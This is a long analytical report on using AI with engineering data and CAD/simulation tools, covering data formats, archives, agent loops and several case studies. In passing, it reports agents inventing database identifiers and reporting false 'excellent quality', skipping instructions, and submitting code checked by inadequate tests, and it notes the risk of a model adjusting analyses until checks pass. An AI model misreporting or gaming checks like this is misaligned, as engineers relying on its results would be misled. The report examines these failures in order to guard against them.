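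| Provenance | Drawing sheet 2; designer's entry, checker's approval of 3 March |

A program can use this data to check that all three datums exist on revision C, that every hole has a tolerance and that the inspection covered every hole. It can also calculate each hole's position error as 2√(Δ*x*² + Δ*y*²), where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the hole's offsets along the two axes. The offset is doubled because the tolerance is a diameter. A hole that is off by 0.08 mm and 0.07 mm has an error of 0.213 mm, so it fails the 0.2 mm tolerance. A program that had only the text "0.2" and treated it as ±0.1 mm along each axis would pass the hole.

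A program can't check from either version whether 0.2 was the right number. If the designer should have specified 0.1, the program will still apply 0.2 to every bracket, whereas an experienced inspector might have questioned it.

Some 3D models display tolerances without storing them as data. CAx-IF's *Recommended Practices for the Representation and Presentation of Product Manufacturing Information* (2024), a guide from an industry forum on CAD data exchange, distinguishes representation, which is the tolerance as data, from presentation, which is what a person sees on the screen. A file can hold only the presentation, as lines drawn beside a hole. A firm that asks its suppliers for "3D models with tolerances" may get only this. The guide also defines validation properties, such as the total number of datums, which the receiving software can recount to check whether anything was lost in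 translation.

### What the main formats carry and leave out

STEP AP242 is an international standard for exchanging product models between CAD systems. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the aerospace and car industries created it by merging two older STEP formats, as part of the move from drawings to models. Many of the standard's machine-readable tolerance definitions come from the second edition, according to STEP Tools, a software company. The fourth edition also covers versions, approvals, changes since the last delivery, process plans, test results and parametric geometry (ISO, 2025).

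In principle, AP242 could carry nearly the whole record above, but a file's contents depend on the software that wrote it and on what the sender chose to export. *STEP-LLM* (2026) treats STEP as a format for finished surfaces and edges, which is all the analyst in the bracket example received. Even that geometry is useful to ordinary software. Rule-based planning programs turn STEP models into machining instructions, and *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models for Accurate, Explainable Manufacturing Process* (2025) reports that they can shorten planning by a factor of 2 to 10, although the rules are brittle.

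Language models have trouble with STEP files because the lines refer to one another by number, and a line may be far from the one it refers to. *STEP-LLM* reorders each file so that related lines sit closer together. Changing identifiers also cause problems, since a face may get a new number every time someone exports the part. MBx-IF's *CAx Recommended Practices* include guidance on persistent identifiers, which the forum last revised in March 2026.

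SysML v2 is a language for describing a whole system, including its requirements, components, connections, behaviour and intended tests. *SysTemp* (2025) describes two forms of each model, one in text that resembles program code and one in a machine-readable format that programs can edit through a standard interface. A SysML model can record the requirement that a bracket must hold a 12 kg pump, along with the test that will verify it. The bracket's detailed shape stays in the CAD file.

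Product lifecycle records hold part numbers, revisions, approvals and change orders. The drawing or CAD model is often only an attachment, so a program can look up who released revision C but not the tolerance in it. *Plant Memory* (2026), a paper on rice-processing equipment, notes that maintenance records typically list the parts used and their cost, but rarely the reason the machine failed. That reason may appear only in a remark such as "grease nahi tha, brg jam", which is mixed Hindi and English for "there was no grease, the bearing jammed".

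A knowledge graph stores things as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links, for example a pump "connected to" a valve. It can join the other formats. *GenAI Workbench* (Bank and Herber, 2026) proposes giving each component one permanent identifier that links its documents, geometry and place in the system, so that an engineer could click on a hole and see the requirement behind it. This is still a concept, with no results yet. A graph contains only the links that a person or program has added.

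None of these formats reliably preserves design intent. The head of AI at Synera, which sells engineering automation software, told Edwards and colleagues that parametric CAD, design written as code, implicit equations and pseudo-code are competing ways to represent it, with no universal standard. The easiest remedy is probably to add a sentence of plain text to the record, such as "6 mm flange because 5 mm cracked in the vibration test", with a link to the test. A program can't confirm the reasoning, but it can show the sentence to whoever next tries to make the flange thinner.

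### The archives that firms actually have

Most of the organisations in the MIT interviews are far from this. An engineer at one large enterprise interviewed 22 of its experts in mission development and found 26 data sources. That is one person's count in one organisation, but others also described data spread across personal hard drives, SharePoint sites, custom databases and shared folders, with several versions of a file and no common naming. Finding an old design could take "weeks or months of back and forth", and often meant finding the person who had drawn it, which one engineer called "people archaeology".

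Many specifications, including quality clauses, tolerances and process notes, exist only in PDFs. PDF drawings don't update when somebody approves a change to the CAD model. At one contract manufacturer, customers send in scans of old PDF parts lists, which staff have to rebuild by hand. Purchase orders, models and quality specifications for the same physical part may share no identifier.

Other knowledge was never written down. The chief technology officer of Inkbit, a 3D-printing company, said that its standard procedures were mostly well documented but that only its employees knew the "craftier knowledge". The chief executive of Alloy Specialties, which machines turbine parts, said that the average employee in a small machine shop is about 55 and the average owner is in their 60s. Some firms interview experts before they retire, and a NASA engineer suggested using AI to extract the few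 new points from an hour of conversation. The same engineer pointed out that this record goes out of date, asking, "what if a new adhesive comes along?" Each recorded rule therefore needs a date and an owner, just as a drawing does.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that data held firms back more than algorithms did. Some of the sources who said this sell data tools, but the chief executive of Alloy Specialties, a machining company, put it most bluntly: "It's not the [AI] tools that are the problem. It's the dataset." Reffitt, in *AI in engineering*, gives a similar account from NCC, a British manufacturing research centre, where engineers are helping to define a common source of design and production data because most systems used across a product's life don't exchange data.

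### From a changed requirement to a new test

*Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao et al., 2026) shows how a firm can use links once it has them. When a carmaker sends a new version of a specification, which may run to hundreds of pages, the supplier has to find every change and then work out which parts of the design and which tests it affects. These two tasks are among the paper's main concerns.

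The team, from the University of Oldenburg and the car-parts maker DENSO, first asked an agent to do the whole comparison in one go. It skipped instructions and made things up, and larger models reduced these problems without removing them. The researchers then split the job into steps:

1. Software divides both versions into sections and stores them in a database with identifiers.
2. A model summarises one section of the new version, without paraphrasing.
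3. A model lists the identifiers of the old sections that match it, and an ordinary program fetches their text.
4. A model compares the texts and describes each change, with word-for-word excerpts from both versions.
5. Programs look for signs of error. If the model has labelled something as new, for example, they check whether similar wording already exists in the old section.

The customers' specifications are confidential, so the researchers tested the third step on two public versions of Automotive SPICE, a standard for assessing development processes. The combined answers of three open models, each with between 20 and 32 billion parameters, included 79% of the matching sections in a reference list that engineers had revised. The researchers then compared each proposed match with randomly chosen old sections and dropped it if too many of those resembled the new text more closely than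 the match did. After this check, 87% of the remaining matches were correct, but the number of reference matches found fell slightly further.

The workflow does much better than the single-prompt method, but it still misses at least a fifth of the matches, and the firm wants to overlook nothing. The figures also cover only section matching. Cheng and colleagues don't report what share of the actual changes the full workflow catches, so an engineer can't yet use it instead of reading the new specification.

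The next stage keeps the requirements, the design and the links between them in SysML v2, using a simplified emergency braking system as the example. An agent updates the design for one changed requirement at a time. After each update, a program recompiles the model and checks for faults such as two outputs feeding the same input. In one recurring failure, every intermediate check passed, but the agent then broke the final file by writing a full stop in place of a double colon. The workflow now falls back on the last version that passed.

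To produce tests, the workflow ties each quantity in a requirement to a named port, state or attribute in the model. If the customer changes the speed range in which the brakes must act, the new tests vary only the speed, around the new limits. An engineer can trace each test back to the change that caused it. The researchers illustrate these later stages but do not measure them. They say parts of the toolchain are in industrial use and have made reviews of changed requirements substantially faster, but they give no figures.

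Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons, wants to build a thread of this kind from requirements through to production and testing. Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence* describes four planned tasks for AI: finding missing parameters and formatting mistakes in 3D product definitions, flagging sensitive information in them before the classification office reviews them, turning documents into elements of system models, and analysing existing system models. Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and the Kansas City National Security Campus are partners. The project has not yet published results, but two of the four tasks prepare or correct data, which suggests that its engineers see data preparation as the source of delay.

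### The same questions with structured and unstructured input

The most direct comparison of data formats comes from chemical plants. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (Alimin and Schweidtmann, 2026) tested language models on one piping and instrumentation diagram, provided as a high-resolution image, as the XML file that CAD software uses, and as a knowledge graph at several levels of detail. The models were asked the same 19 questions about each version, such as the design flow rate of a pump or which valves would isolate a tank. Scores run from 0 to 1.

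| Input | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | Cost per question with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.76 | 0.55 | $0.010 |
| XML file | 0.89 | 0.71 | $0.175 |
| Complete graph | 0.90 | 0.71 | $0.113 |
| Simplified graph | 0.94 | 0.78 | $0.027 |

Most of the gain comes from moving from the image to any structured form. Converting the XML file into an equally detailed graph added almost nothing to the score. Cutting the graph down to the items and relations that matter to an engineer helped further, and reduced the input from about 66,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to about 7,000, compared with about 150,000 for the XML file. When the question called for several items at once, such as a list of all the valves with their specifications, GPT-5 scored 0.61 from the image, 0.74 from the XML file and 1.00 from the simplified graph. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models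 Using Grounded Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle by turning a STEP assembly into a product graph and giving the language model only the part it needs for the current assembly step.

The score of 0.94 is the average of another model's grades for each answer's relatedness, completeness, correctness and coherence, not the share of answers that were right. One answer gave the wrong set pressure for a safety valve and still scored 0.6 for relatedness. The diagram was simple, each test ran only twice, and the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 0.83 from the image, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5. With that much unexplained variation, the gap between image and graph is probably real for GPT-5, but the five-point gap between the XML file and the simplified graph may not be.

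Chethan, who works at Siemens, tested whether an agent uses identifiers that exist. The agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, answered 72 routine questions about six simulated sites by calling database tools. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, it invented identifiers for 31 of the questions (43%). When they accepted only values from a structured description of the plant, it invented none. During development, someone asked the agent about faults at a bonding station with the identifier S4. It searched for "BOND-1", found no rows and reported excellent quality, although that station had the worst fault record on the line that week.

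The zero is expected, since the tools reject anything that isn't on the list. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of permitted values would probably have removed most of the errors without the rest of the structure. The other figures are hard to use because the paper includes 27 empty results among the 31 invented identifiers in its text but counts them separately in its table. The practical lesson is still easy to apply. When a query returns nothing, the tool should report whether there were no faults or the station doesn't exist.

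Structuring data can also lose information, as the racing-rulebook test by Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues showed. Text chunks are easy for software to handle, but they can break up tables, and they lack the links that make data structured in the sense used here.

These experiments tested question answering and database queries, not design. They support the claim that structuring data reduces errors when a model has to find an exact value or trace a connection. None of them compared designs of the same part made from a scanned archive and from a clean record, which is the comparison a firm would most want before paying to clean its data.

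### Could the models sort out the mess themselves?

Models keep getting better at reading, but the evidence on drawings doesn't yet favour leaving a firm's archive as it is and waiting. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about 107 complete engineering drawings. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 52.65% across three fields and 58.81% on mechanical drawings, with no credit for partly correct answers. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or later models, which may do better.

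Some of the shortfall is easy to fix. Adding four overlapping close-ups to the image of the whole sheet raised four models' average score from 36.38% to 49.34%. But in the sample of errors that Li and colleagues classified, only 12.1% were failures to read a local detail. The largest group, at 47.3%, were failures to work out how things on the sheet relate to one another. A structured record stores those relations explicitly.

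If a model reads each dimension correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will read a drawing with 40 dimensions perfectly only about 67% of the time (0.99^40). That risk recurs with every new task that starts from the scan. If the model transcribes the drawing once and an engineer corrects the transcription, later tasks can start from an approved record.

AI can now do much of the work of structuring engineering data. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a commercial AI model translates a written requirement into SysML v2, a checking tool lists the errors, and the AI model corrects them until none remain. This check shows only that the result follows the rules of the language. A system model can pass it and still be unfaithful to the source, for example by giving the weight of a pump that has since been replaced.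 The engineer's job therefore shifts from typing the record to checking it against the source.

That is still a large saving, and it weakens the argument that "data first" means cleaning a firm's whole archive before using AI. To run its gate, the bracket team needs only the hole positions, tolerances, loads and space limits for one part, not 30 years of drawings. An AI draft with a careful reviewer could supply those in far less time than a company-wide data programme would take. Chethan estimates 4 to 8 hours to write the structured description of a plant once the inputs are known, plus one to three days of research. But those plants were simulated, most had six stations, and the developers already knew every name in them. In an old factory, someone has to find out the names first, and two departments may not agree on what "cycle time" means.

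### When the archive records a compromise

Even a clean archive of past designs can be poor training data. An engineer at a large firm advised against training a model on expert designs, because one expert "was making a lot of stuff up, even though he's one of our best". Designers work to deadlines with the materials and software available at the time. Suppose an old bracket has a 9 mm flange because the supplier had only 9 mm plate in stock. A model trained on hundreds of such brackets will tend to propose 9 mm flanges, and if data cleaning has removed the handwritten note about the plate, nobody will be able to see why.

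This is a serious objection to using the archive as training data, but it matters less when an agent looks up a fact, such as the bracket's weight or alloy, because the fact is true whether or not the design was good. Edwards and colleagues report that some organisations propose using old designs only for inspiration and relying on physics-based optimisation and expert review for new ones.

Provenance records can show whether a design was approved outright, approved as an exception, or withdrawn after a failure, so an agent can exclude the last two. Engineers should also be able to mark the reason for a choice as unknown. No format can recover a reason that nobody wrote down, but the next designer will at least know to rerun the analysis instead of copying the design.

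### Data that may not leave the site

Rules and contracts limit where much of the most valuable engineering data can go. Interviewees at US defence and aerospace firms cited ITAR, the rules on exporting military technology, and CMMC, a cybersecurity certification scheme for defence contractors. Commercial customers add their own terms. One AI developer said, "BMW doesn't want their parts on the same machine as Volkswagen." These are practitioners' accounts, and the legal position depends on the data and the contract, so a firm needs a ruling from its export-control staff before anyone uploads a drawing.

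Where the rules allow a hosted model, the supplier can isolate each customer's data. AllSpice, which reviews circuit designs, gives the model a customer's data as context for the task but does not train on it. A robotics start-up sets up separate cloud storage for some foreign customers in their own countries. The customer gets a strong model but pays for the separate environment and still has to trust the supplier.

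Other firms have to run the model on their own machines. The head of manufacturing at a defence technology company said it was "almost always looking for things that can actually be deployed on prem". Models run this way are less capable, at least on modest hardware. Alimin and Schweidtmann ran five open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on a desktop computer with 24 GB of memory. Given the whole simplified graph, these models scored between 0.28 and 0.43, while the hosted GPT-5-mini scored 0.91 at less than half a cent per question. None of the open models could read the image, and none finished with the XML file within 15 minutes. In the drawing test by Li and colleagues, the best open model scored 24.79%, less than half the score of the best closed one. Bigger machines and newer open models would narrow these gaps, but at extra expense.

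Good data makes up for part of this. When Alimin and Schweidtmann's software first picked out the relevant parts of the graph, the same five local models scored between 0.59 and 0.72. Cheng and colleagues also used open models throughout their section-matching test, and compensated for the models' mistakes with small steps and ordinary programs. Once a tolerance is in a record, a program can check it without a language model, so the check can run anywhere.

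Classified work may require air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. An engineering manager at a major defence contractor described removable drives locked in a safe and said that air-gapped systems are "really, really complicated to initiate and stand up". Staff also have to carry in every new model and software update by hand, so the tools on these systems tend to be older than those outside.

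Federated training, in which each site sends out only its changes to a shared model, is the least proven option. *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (Sandia Lab News, 2026) reports that Sandia presented federated language models for the data of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US weapons programme, but gives no method, results or cost. The sites would first need to describe their data in compatible ways, which many firms have not managed between their own departments. The finished model might also reveal something about its training data, so the data's owners would still have to agree on who may use the model.

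Structured data increases the risk of disclosing sensitive information to vendors. Sandia plans to have AI flag sensitive content, partly because its engineers expect to send vendors more data inside each model. A drawing of the bracket gives a machine shop the shape and the tolerances. The full record could also reveal the load, the aircraft and the test that an earlier version failed, so someone has to remove those links before sending the file.

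## Connecting AI to design and simulation software

To redesign a bracket, an engineer changes the CAD model, simulates it, and repeats the loop if the stresses are too high. An agent can do the same if it can operate the CAD and simulation software. How far an engineer can rely on the result depends partly on how much of the loop the language model writes rather than leaves to ordinary, tested software.

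### Once round the loop

Agents for CAD and simulation differ in their details, but the more careful ones work roughly like this:

1. The model turns the request into a specification. "Redesign the bracket for the 15 kg pump" becomes a file with fixed fields for the available space, material, supports, loads and limits, each with its unit.
2. An ordinary program checks the file. It rejects missing fields, impossible material values and a part with too few supports to hold it still.
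3. The agent calls the CAD program, the mesher and the solver, either by writing scripts or through functions that accept only inputs in a fixed format.
4. Programs collect the results, such as error messages, mesh quality, highest stress and mass.
5. If a run fails or a value breaks a limit, the agent changes something and repeats the step. It stops when every limit holds or it runs out of attempts.
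6. Software logs each call, input file and result, so that an engineer can later find the run behind any number.

In *VFEAgent*, Zhang, Lao and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind for Abaqus, a commercial finite element package. Their system reads a drawing and a text description and writes a specification. It then checks the specification's format, the supports, whether the material values are plausible, and whether every dimension on the drawing is included. It writes a script only after these checks, and another program scans the script for missing or dangerous commands. If the script still fails after up to three rounds of repair, the system uses a fixed template instead.

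In the tests, every script ran to completion and the system never had to fall back on the template. But the part of the system that reads drawings scored only 0.60 out of 1 for detecting supports and other boundary conditions, and 0.65 for working out which members connect. A script can run without errors even when the system has misread the drawing, so the first step needs a human check more than the third does.

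### How much should the model write?

A model has the most freedom when it writes the analysis program itself. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 17 finite element programming tasks, such as computing how a thin plate bends, and let six of the models run and revise their code. Claude Opus 5, in a simple agent set-up, had a 96.5% chance of producing at least one correct program in three attempts, which helps only if the engineer can tell which attempt is correct. Its chance of getting all three right was only 77.1%.

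Agents often fail to detect errors in their own code. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which an agent finished and submitted wrong code. In 73.1% of them, the agent's tests covered too little, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same mistake as the code. The study's best results came from an exploratory set-up in which one agent wrote the code and another wrote the tests. That set-up had a 97.6% rate of at least one success in three attempts and an 88.8% rate of success in all three.

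*A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) describes a system that keeps the AI model away from the solver. The model interprets the request and writes the geometry if needed. Human-written templates supply the equations and the solver code for FEniCS, an open-source simulation package. If the geometry is faulty, the model gets up to three attempts at it. If the solver fails, the software refines the mesh or adjusts the solver settings by fixed rules, without involving the model.

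A middle course is to have the model write input files for software that engineers already use. The system in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) does this for three structural analysis packages, OpenSees, SAP2000 and ETABS. Because all three input files come from one description, an engineer can compare the results. A disagreement would reveal a mistake in one of the files, but the comparison would not catch a load that the model misread before writing any of them.

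Templates cover only the problems their authors foresaw, and *VFEAgent* criticises earlier systems for merely filling in parameters. That criticism is fair for a one-off structure. For high-consequence work that recurs, such as a series of brackets under the same kind of load, a tested template seems the better choice because it leaves the AI model far fewer ways to go wrong.

The loop also needs something to control it. *CAX-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes scripts in the command language of Ansys, another simulation package. In this system, an ordinary program starts the tools, counts the retries and decides when to stop. If the model controlled the loop, it could keep adjusting the analysis until a check happened to pass.

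### Where the calls fail

Some failures stop the loop with an error message. The worse ones let it carry on.

| Failure | Example on the bracket | Does the software report it? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong units | A load of 900 pounds-force goes in as 900 newtons | No | Store a unit with every value and convert in code |
| Geometry that will not rebuild | A wider flange leaves no room for a rounded corner | Usually | Make a smaller change or rebuild the feature |
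| Broken mesh | Badly shaped elements around a tight curve | Usually | Refine the mesh there |
| Lost element names | The support refers to a group of elements that vanished on remeshing | Sometimes | Find the region again by its position |
| Solver abort | The calculation does not converge | Yes | Apply the load in smaller steps or loosen the tolerance |
| Broken design limit | The stress exceeds the allowable value | Only if a program compares them | Change the design |

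The units error is the most dangerous in the table. Many finite element solvers accept numbers without units, so the run finishes normally and the stresses come out at less than a quarter of their true value. Loosening a tolerance is a subtler risk because the solver may finish with a less accurate answer. The log should record every loosened tolerance, and an analyst should be wary of a final result that depends on one.

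Language models also introduce errors of their own. *VFEAgent* classifies the errors that general-purpose models made when writing Abaqus scripts. In 45% of the failures, the script typically defined the whole model correctly but never submitted the job, so the solver did not start. Another 30% called commands that do not exist. The remaining 25% tried to get a clean start by deleting a protected object, which crashed Abaqus. A program can easily catch these errors before the script runs, but that does not ensure that the model can solve the whole problem. *CAX-Agent* cites an earlier benchmark in which 88% of a model's commands were executable, but completing the whole problem remained difficult.

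### Software and suppliers with no way in

All of this assumes that an agent can access the software. Edwards and colleagues heard in nearly all their interviews that older engineering tools make this hard. Many have no interface for outside programs and offer important functions only through menus and mouse clicks. Some must open their full graphical window to run, so they cannot run in the background on a server. These tools tend to exchange data by exporting files, the step where the bracket lost its named dimensions. Few keep a structured record of what the user did, which makes an agent's work hard to audit.

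CATIA, Abaqus and Ansys, which are among the largest packages, all accept scripts, but the interfaces can be old. Abaqus 2022 runs scripts in Python 2.7, which the Python developers stopped supporting in 2020. *VFEAgent* therefore had to run its agents in Python 3.9 and pass each script to an isolated Python 2.7 environment.

Companies can rarely replace their engineering software. A research engineer at a large enterprise said the company had used the CAD package Pro/Engineer since the 1990s and that "changing tools is incredibly difficult". Customised features, old files, trained staff and regulatory certificates depend on the existing package. Synera's head of AI told Edwards and colleagues that language models are improving much faster than engineering software.

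Firms can build their own connections, press vendors to modernise, move to newer software, or run AI alongside the old tools and transfer data between them by hand. An engineer at Autodesk described plug-ins that add AI to existing tools. But each plug-in works with only one product and usually can't reach its deepest functions. Several interviewees hoped for a common standard such as the Model Context Protocol, which defines how AI models call outside tools. In March 2026, however, Edwards and colleagues still described the protocol's widespread adoption as aspirational.

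A firm can start by opening only part of a package to an agent. The bracket loop needs just four operations: change a dimension, rebuild the part, mesh it and solve. A few hundred lines of code around those four would let an agent run the loop while the rest of the package stays closed to it.

Suppliers are harder to connect because the firm does not control their systems. "There's no API for machine shops," a NASA engineer said, meaning that software has no interface for requesting a price or delivery date. Most component suppliers do not have one either, and for more advanced components, the technical details and prices may be available only from a salesperson. Even when an agent can work out the hole size on a bracket, someone still has to phone the shop to check that it can drill the hole.

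### What simulation adds to generated geometry

A generative CAD model can produce a shape, or a program that draws one, directly from a request. Developers have mostly judged these models by how closely the shape matches a reference, which does not test whether the part will carry a load. Some have added a visual check, in which a second model checks images of the part and prompts the first to correct it.

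*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) adds simulation. The input is a structured load case that defines the available space, the supports and the forces. It identifies each support by its coordinates, for example everything between 0 and 50 mm from the left edge, which avoids the problem of lost names. One agent plans the part, another writes the CAD code, and a third inspects the geometry. A fourth runs a finite element analysis and reports where the part is too weak or too heavy. The agents can read the results of the physics checks but cannot change them.

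The agents aimed for a safety factor between 2 and 5, using as little material as possible. The safety factor is the stress at which the material starts to deform permanently, divided by the highest stress in the part. The agents had up to ten attempts at each problem. They reached the target range in 49 of 83 runs (59%) with simulation feedback and in 6 of 27 (22%) with visual feedback alone.

This is good evidence that simulation helps, although the groups are small and unequal, and newer models have replaced the four in the test. It helped mostly by removing unnecessary material. Without simulation, at least half the designs from each model were too strong, which wastes metal but doesn't endanger anyone. With simulation, the share that was too weak fell from 29% to 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed at 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent can learn from feedback that a part is too weak and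 still fail to fix it, so the loop still needs a final check that every design must pass.

Most problems arose before the solver ran. About 97% of the CAD programs ran, but the mesher could handle only 76% to 88% of the shapes, depending on the AI model. Designs failed most often because they extended beyond the permitted space or consisted of pieces that did not touch. 86% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's designs exceeded the space limits, compared with 9% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, whose parts were simpler.

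Berger and colleagues also compare generative and agentic methods with their own hybrid of agents and physics, but they offer limited evidence. They report that their CAD programs ran 3.4% more often than those of an agentic system with visual checks, and that their parts averaged 83 faces, compared with 24 in the dataset behind earlier methods. More faces make a part more complicated but not necessarily better. They did not score the earlier systems on the same load cases, so the trial with and without simulation is the stronger evidence for the hybrid.

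A fairer comparison is with topology optimisation, an established method that starts with a solid block and removes material that carries little load. It took an average of 18.6 seconds on the same problems. The paper reports 28.7 seconds for the agents, but it gives the same figure for a single iteration, and the models needed 2.5 to 6 iterations on average, so a full run probably takes one to three minutes. The agents' advantage is that they produce an editable CAD model, whereas someone has to redraw the output of topology optimisation by hand.

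### Searching with a surrogate, then confirming

When each simulation is slow, a team can search with a surrogate model and run the full simulation only on the most promising designs. *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a tailgate derived from a Hyundai production model. The framework generates designs with a small diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and uses no language model. The diffusion model outputs 13 numbers instead of a shape.

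Each number sets a dimension in an existing CATIA assembly, such as the width of the rear glass or the length of the gas lifter. CATIA then rebuilds the tailgate, so the result keeps its design history and stays editable. To prepare the assembly, the team worked with Hyundai's experts to choose the 13 dimensions from about 130 and to redefine many positions as offsets from shared reference points, so that related features would move together.

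The team then tried 200 combinations, each within the permitted range for every dimension. Five failed in CATIA, mostly at rounded edges and corners, and six more failed while the software prepared the mesh, so keeping every dimension within its range does not guarantee a valid part. The other 189 combinations produced tailgates with a known mass, stiffness and stress.

The team trained the surrogate on 151 of these and tested it on the other 38. Its average error was 0.03% for mass and 5.8% for displacement, the distance the tailgate moves under a twisting load. The generator used these predictions to steer towards light, stiff designs. The team picked candidates that struck different balances between weight and stiffness, rebuilt them in CATIA and ran the full simulation on each. The balanced design was 7.1% lighter than the original and moved 29.4% less.

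All the selected designs rebuilt successfully, but the full simulation showed that the surrogate's predicted displacement was off by 20.5% for the lightest of the designs reported in detail. The true value happened to be lower, so the error was harmless this time. Two other light designs exceeded the allowable stress by less than 2%, which the search could not have avoided because the surrogate did not predict stress. An optimiser tends to push designs to the edge of the data, where a surrogate has the fewest examples to learn from, so a low average error does not mean the surrogate is accurate for the design a firm wants to build.

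It is less clear that the project needed a generative model. Lee and colleagues compared theirs with NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm that creates new designs by combining and altering the best so far. The generative model did better when each method was limited to 100 surrogate evaluations, the two were about even at 500, and NSGA-II was better beyond roughly 700. Since a surrogate evaluation takes very little computation, a firm could run NSGA-II for 2,000. The rebuilt CATIA model, the surrogate and the final simulation would be just as useful with either search method. The study also covers only one tailgate and one type of load.

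### A floating foundation for a 20 MW turbine

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) took closed-loop design furthest in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*. Their agent, from Zhejiang University, designed a steel platform to hold a 20-megawatt wind turbine in deep water. The concept received approval from a classification society, an organisation that sets technical rules for ships and offshore structures and checks designs against them.

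The agent works in four phases. First, a language model turns the owner's requirements, the sea conditions at the site and the society's rules into a structured specification. In the second phase, it calls a series of conventional programs:

- FreeCAD defines where material may go, starting from a published reference platform.
- An optimiser coupled to the solver CalculiX removes lightly loaded material, leaving a layout of columns and braces.
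- Another program scales the layout up. It keeps the vertical dimensions and multiplies the horizontal ones by the square root of the ratio of the new power to the old, so going from 5 to 20 MW would double them. It then adjusts the result to save steel while keeping the platform's steady tilt to 5° or less.
- A search algorithm sets the diameter and wall thickness of each tube over 100 rounds.
- Zwind, a specialised simulator, calculates how the wind, waves, structure and turbine controls act together.

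The third phase produces drawings and a report, and in the fourth an internal reviewer scores the design.

In the system Yu and colleagues describe, the model can call only approved tools, and software checks the format of each input before the tool runs. Every phase returns logs, measurements and a retry flag. If the flag is set or a measurement breaks a limit, the agent makes a predefined change to the settings and repeats the phase. For example, if an element group loses its name, the software maps the name again, and if the design fails a strength limit, the optimiser alters the dimensions. Yu and colleagues call this replanning deterministic but acknowledge that randomness in the language model affects the higher-level decisions. For regulatory submissions, they recommend several runs with fixed versions of every tool.

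The finished design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration project that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. This saves about 450 tonnes, or 8.1%, across the whole platform. The team also reports that the cost per kilowatt fell by 8.1%, from ¥19,800 to ¥18,197. But multiplying the old cost by the ratio of the two steel figures gives ¥18,197, so the new cost is probably an estimate scaled from the steel use, not an independent saving.

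The agent had human help and did not start level with the 200 people it was compared with. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation both co-wrote the paper, and the chief engineer supplied the design data. The agent also had mature simulation software and about three person-months of set-up work by specialists. Its design is still a concept, with no weld maps or inspection schedules, and it accounts for manufacturing limits only approximately, so detailed design could add back some of the steel. The saving is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it on a platform that a yard could build.

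### What the internal reviewer measures

The agent can generate thousands of candidates, far too many to send to a classification society. The internal reviewer therefore gives each one five scores out of 100 and combines them:

*S* = 0.15 × capacity + 0.30 × steel use + 0.25 × cost + 0.15 × ease of construction + 0.15 × fatigue life

The agent can stop when *S* is at least 85 and no single score is below 60. Yu and colleagues say this threshold faithfully predicts professional regulatory judgement.

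That description doesn't match the formula. Steel and cost make up 55% of the total score, and fatigue life only 15%. A design with the minimum score of 60 for fatigue life and 90 for everything else would score 85.5 and pass. None of the five scores measures strength, stability or the mooring lines, and the reviewer doesn't run any simulations. Thinner steel raises the score even when it reduces the safety margin.

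The agent's safety checks are separate from its score, which ranks designs by how competitive they are. Before the agent can stop, calculations must show that the design stays within limits on strength, fatigue, normal operation and accidental damage. Discarding candidates early by score can at worst lose a good design, but replacing these checks with the score could let through a cheap platform that breaks.

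The team calibrated the reviewer on 11 real floating wind projects, including TuQiang, then scored the same projects against published rules from DNV, another classification society, and compared the two sets of scores. The rank correlation was 0.717, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If that figure is based on 11 independent projects, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, or from a weak correlation to a very strong one. The team also reports close agreement for 89% of projects, although no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage.

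The main problem is that both sets of scores came from the team, and a larger sample would not fix that. Neither set includes a regulator's decision about a design. The threshold of 85 also has little to do with approval. It is the 90th percentile among reference projects that had passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten of those projects scored below it.

### What one approval at concept level shows

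The team submitted its highest-scoring candidate, which scored 91, to the China Classification Society for Approval in Principle. This approval is a technical endorsement that a concept is feasible and complies with the relevant rules. It does not replace approval of the detailed design, inspection during construction or final certification.

The society reviewed drawings and calculations for stability, strength, motion in waves and mooring. Its experts asked three rounds of questions, the first about the reasoning behind the design and its basic stability, the second about its strength and fatigue life, and the third about the moorings and the platform's behaviour in extreme conditions. Berger and colleagues' bracket-like parts and the Hyundai tailgate had no comparable outside review. The society's approval is good evidence that an agent of this kind can contribute to a concept that independent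 experts find sound.

The approval is poor evidence that the internal reviewer is accurate. To show that a score of 85 predicts approval, the team would have to submit designs that scored above and below 85 and see which ones passed. It submitted only one, so the result doesn't rule out that the society would also have approved a design that scored 70.

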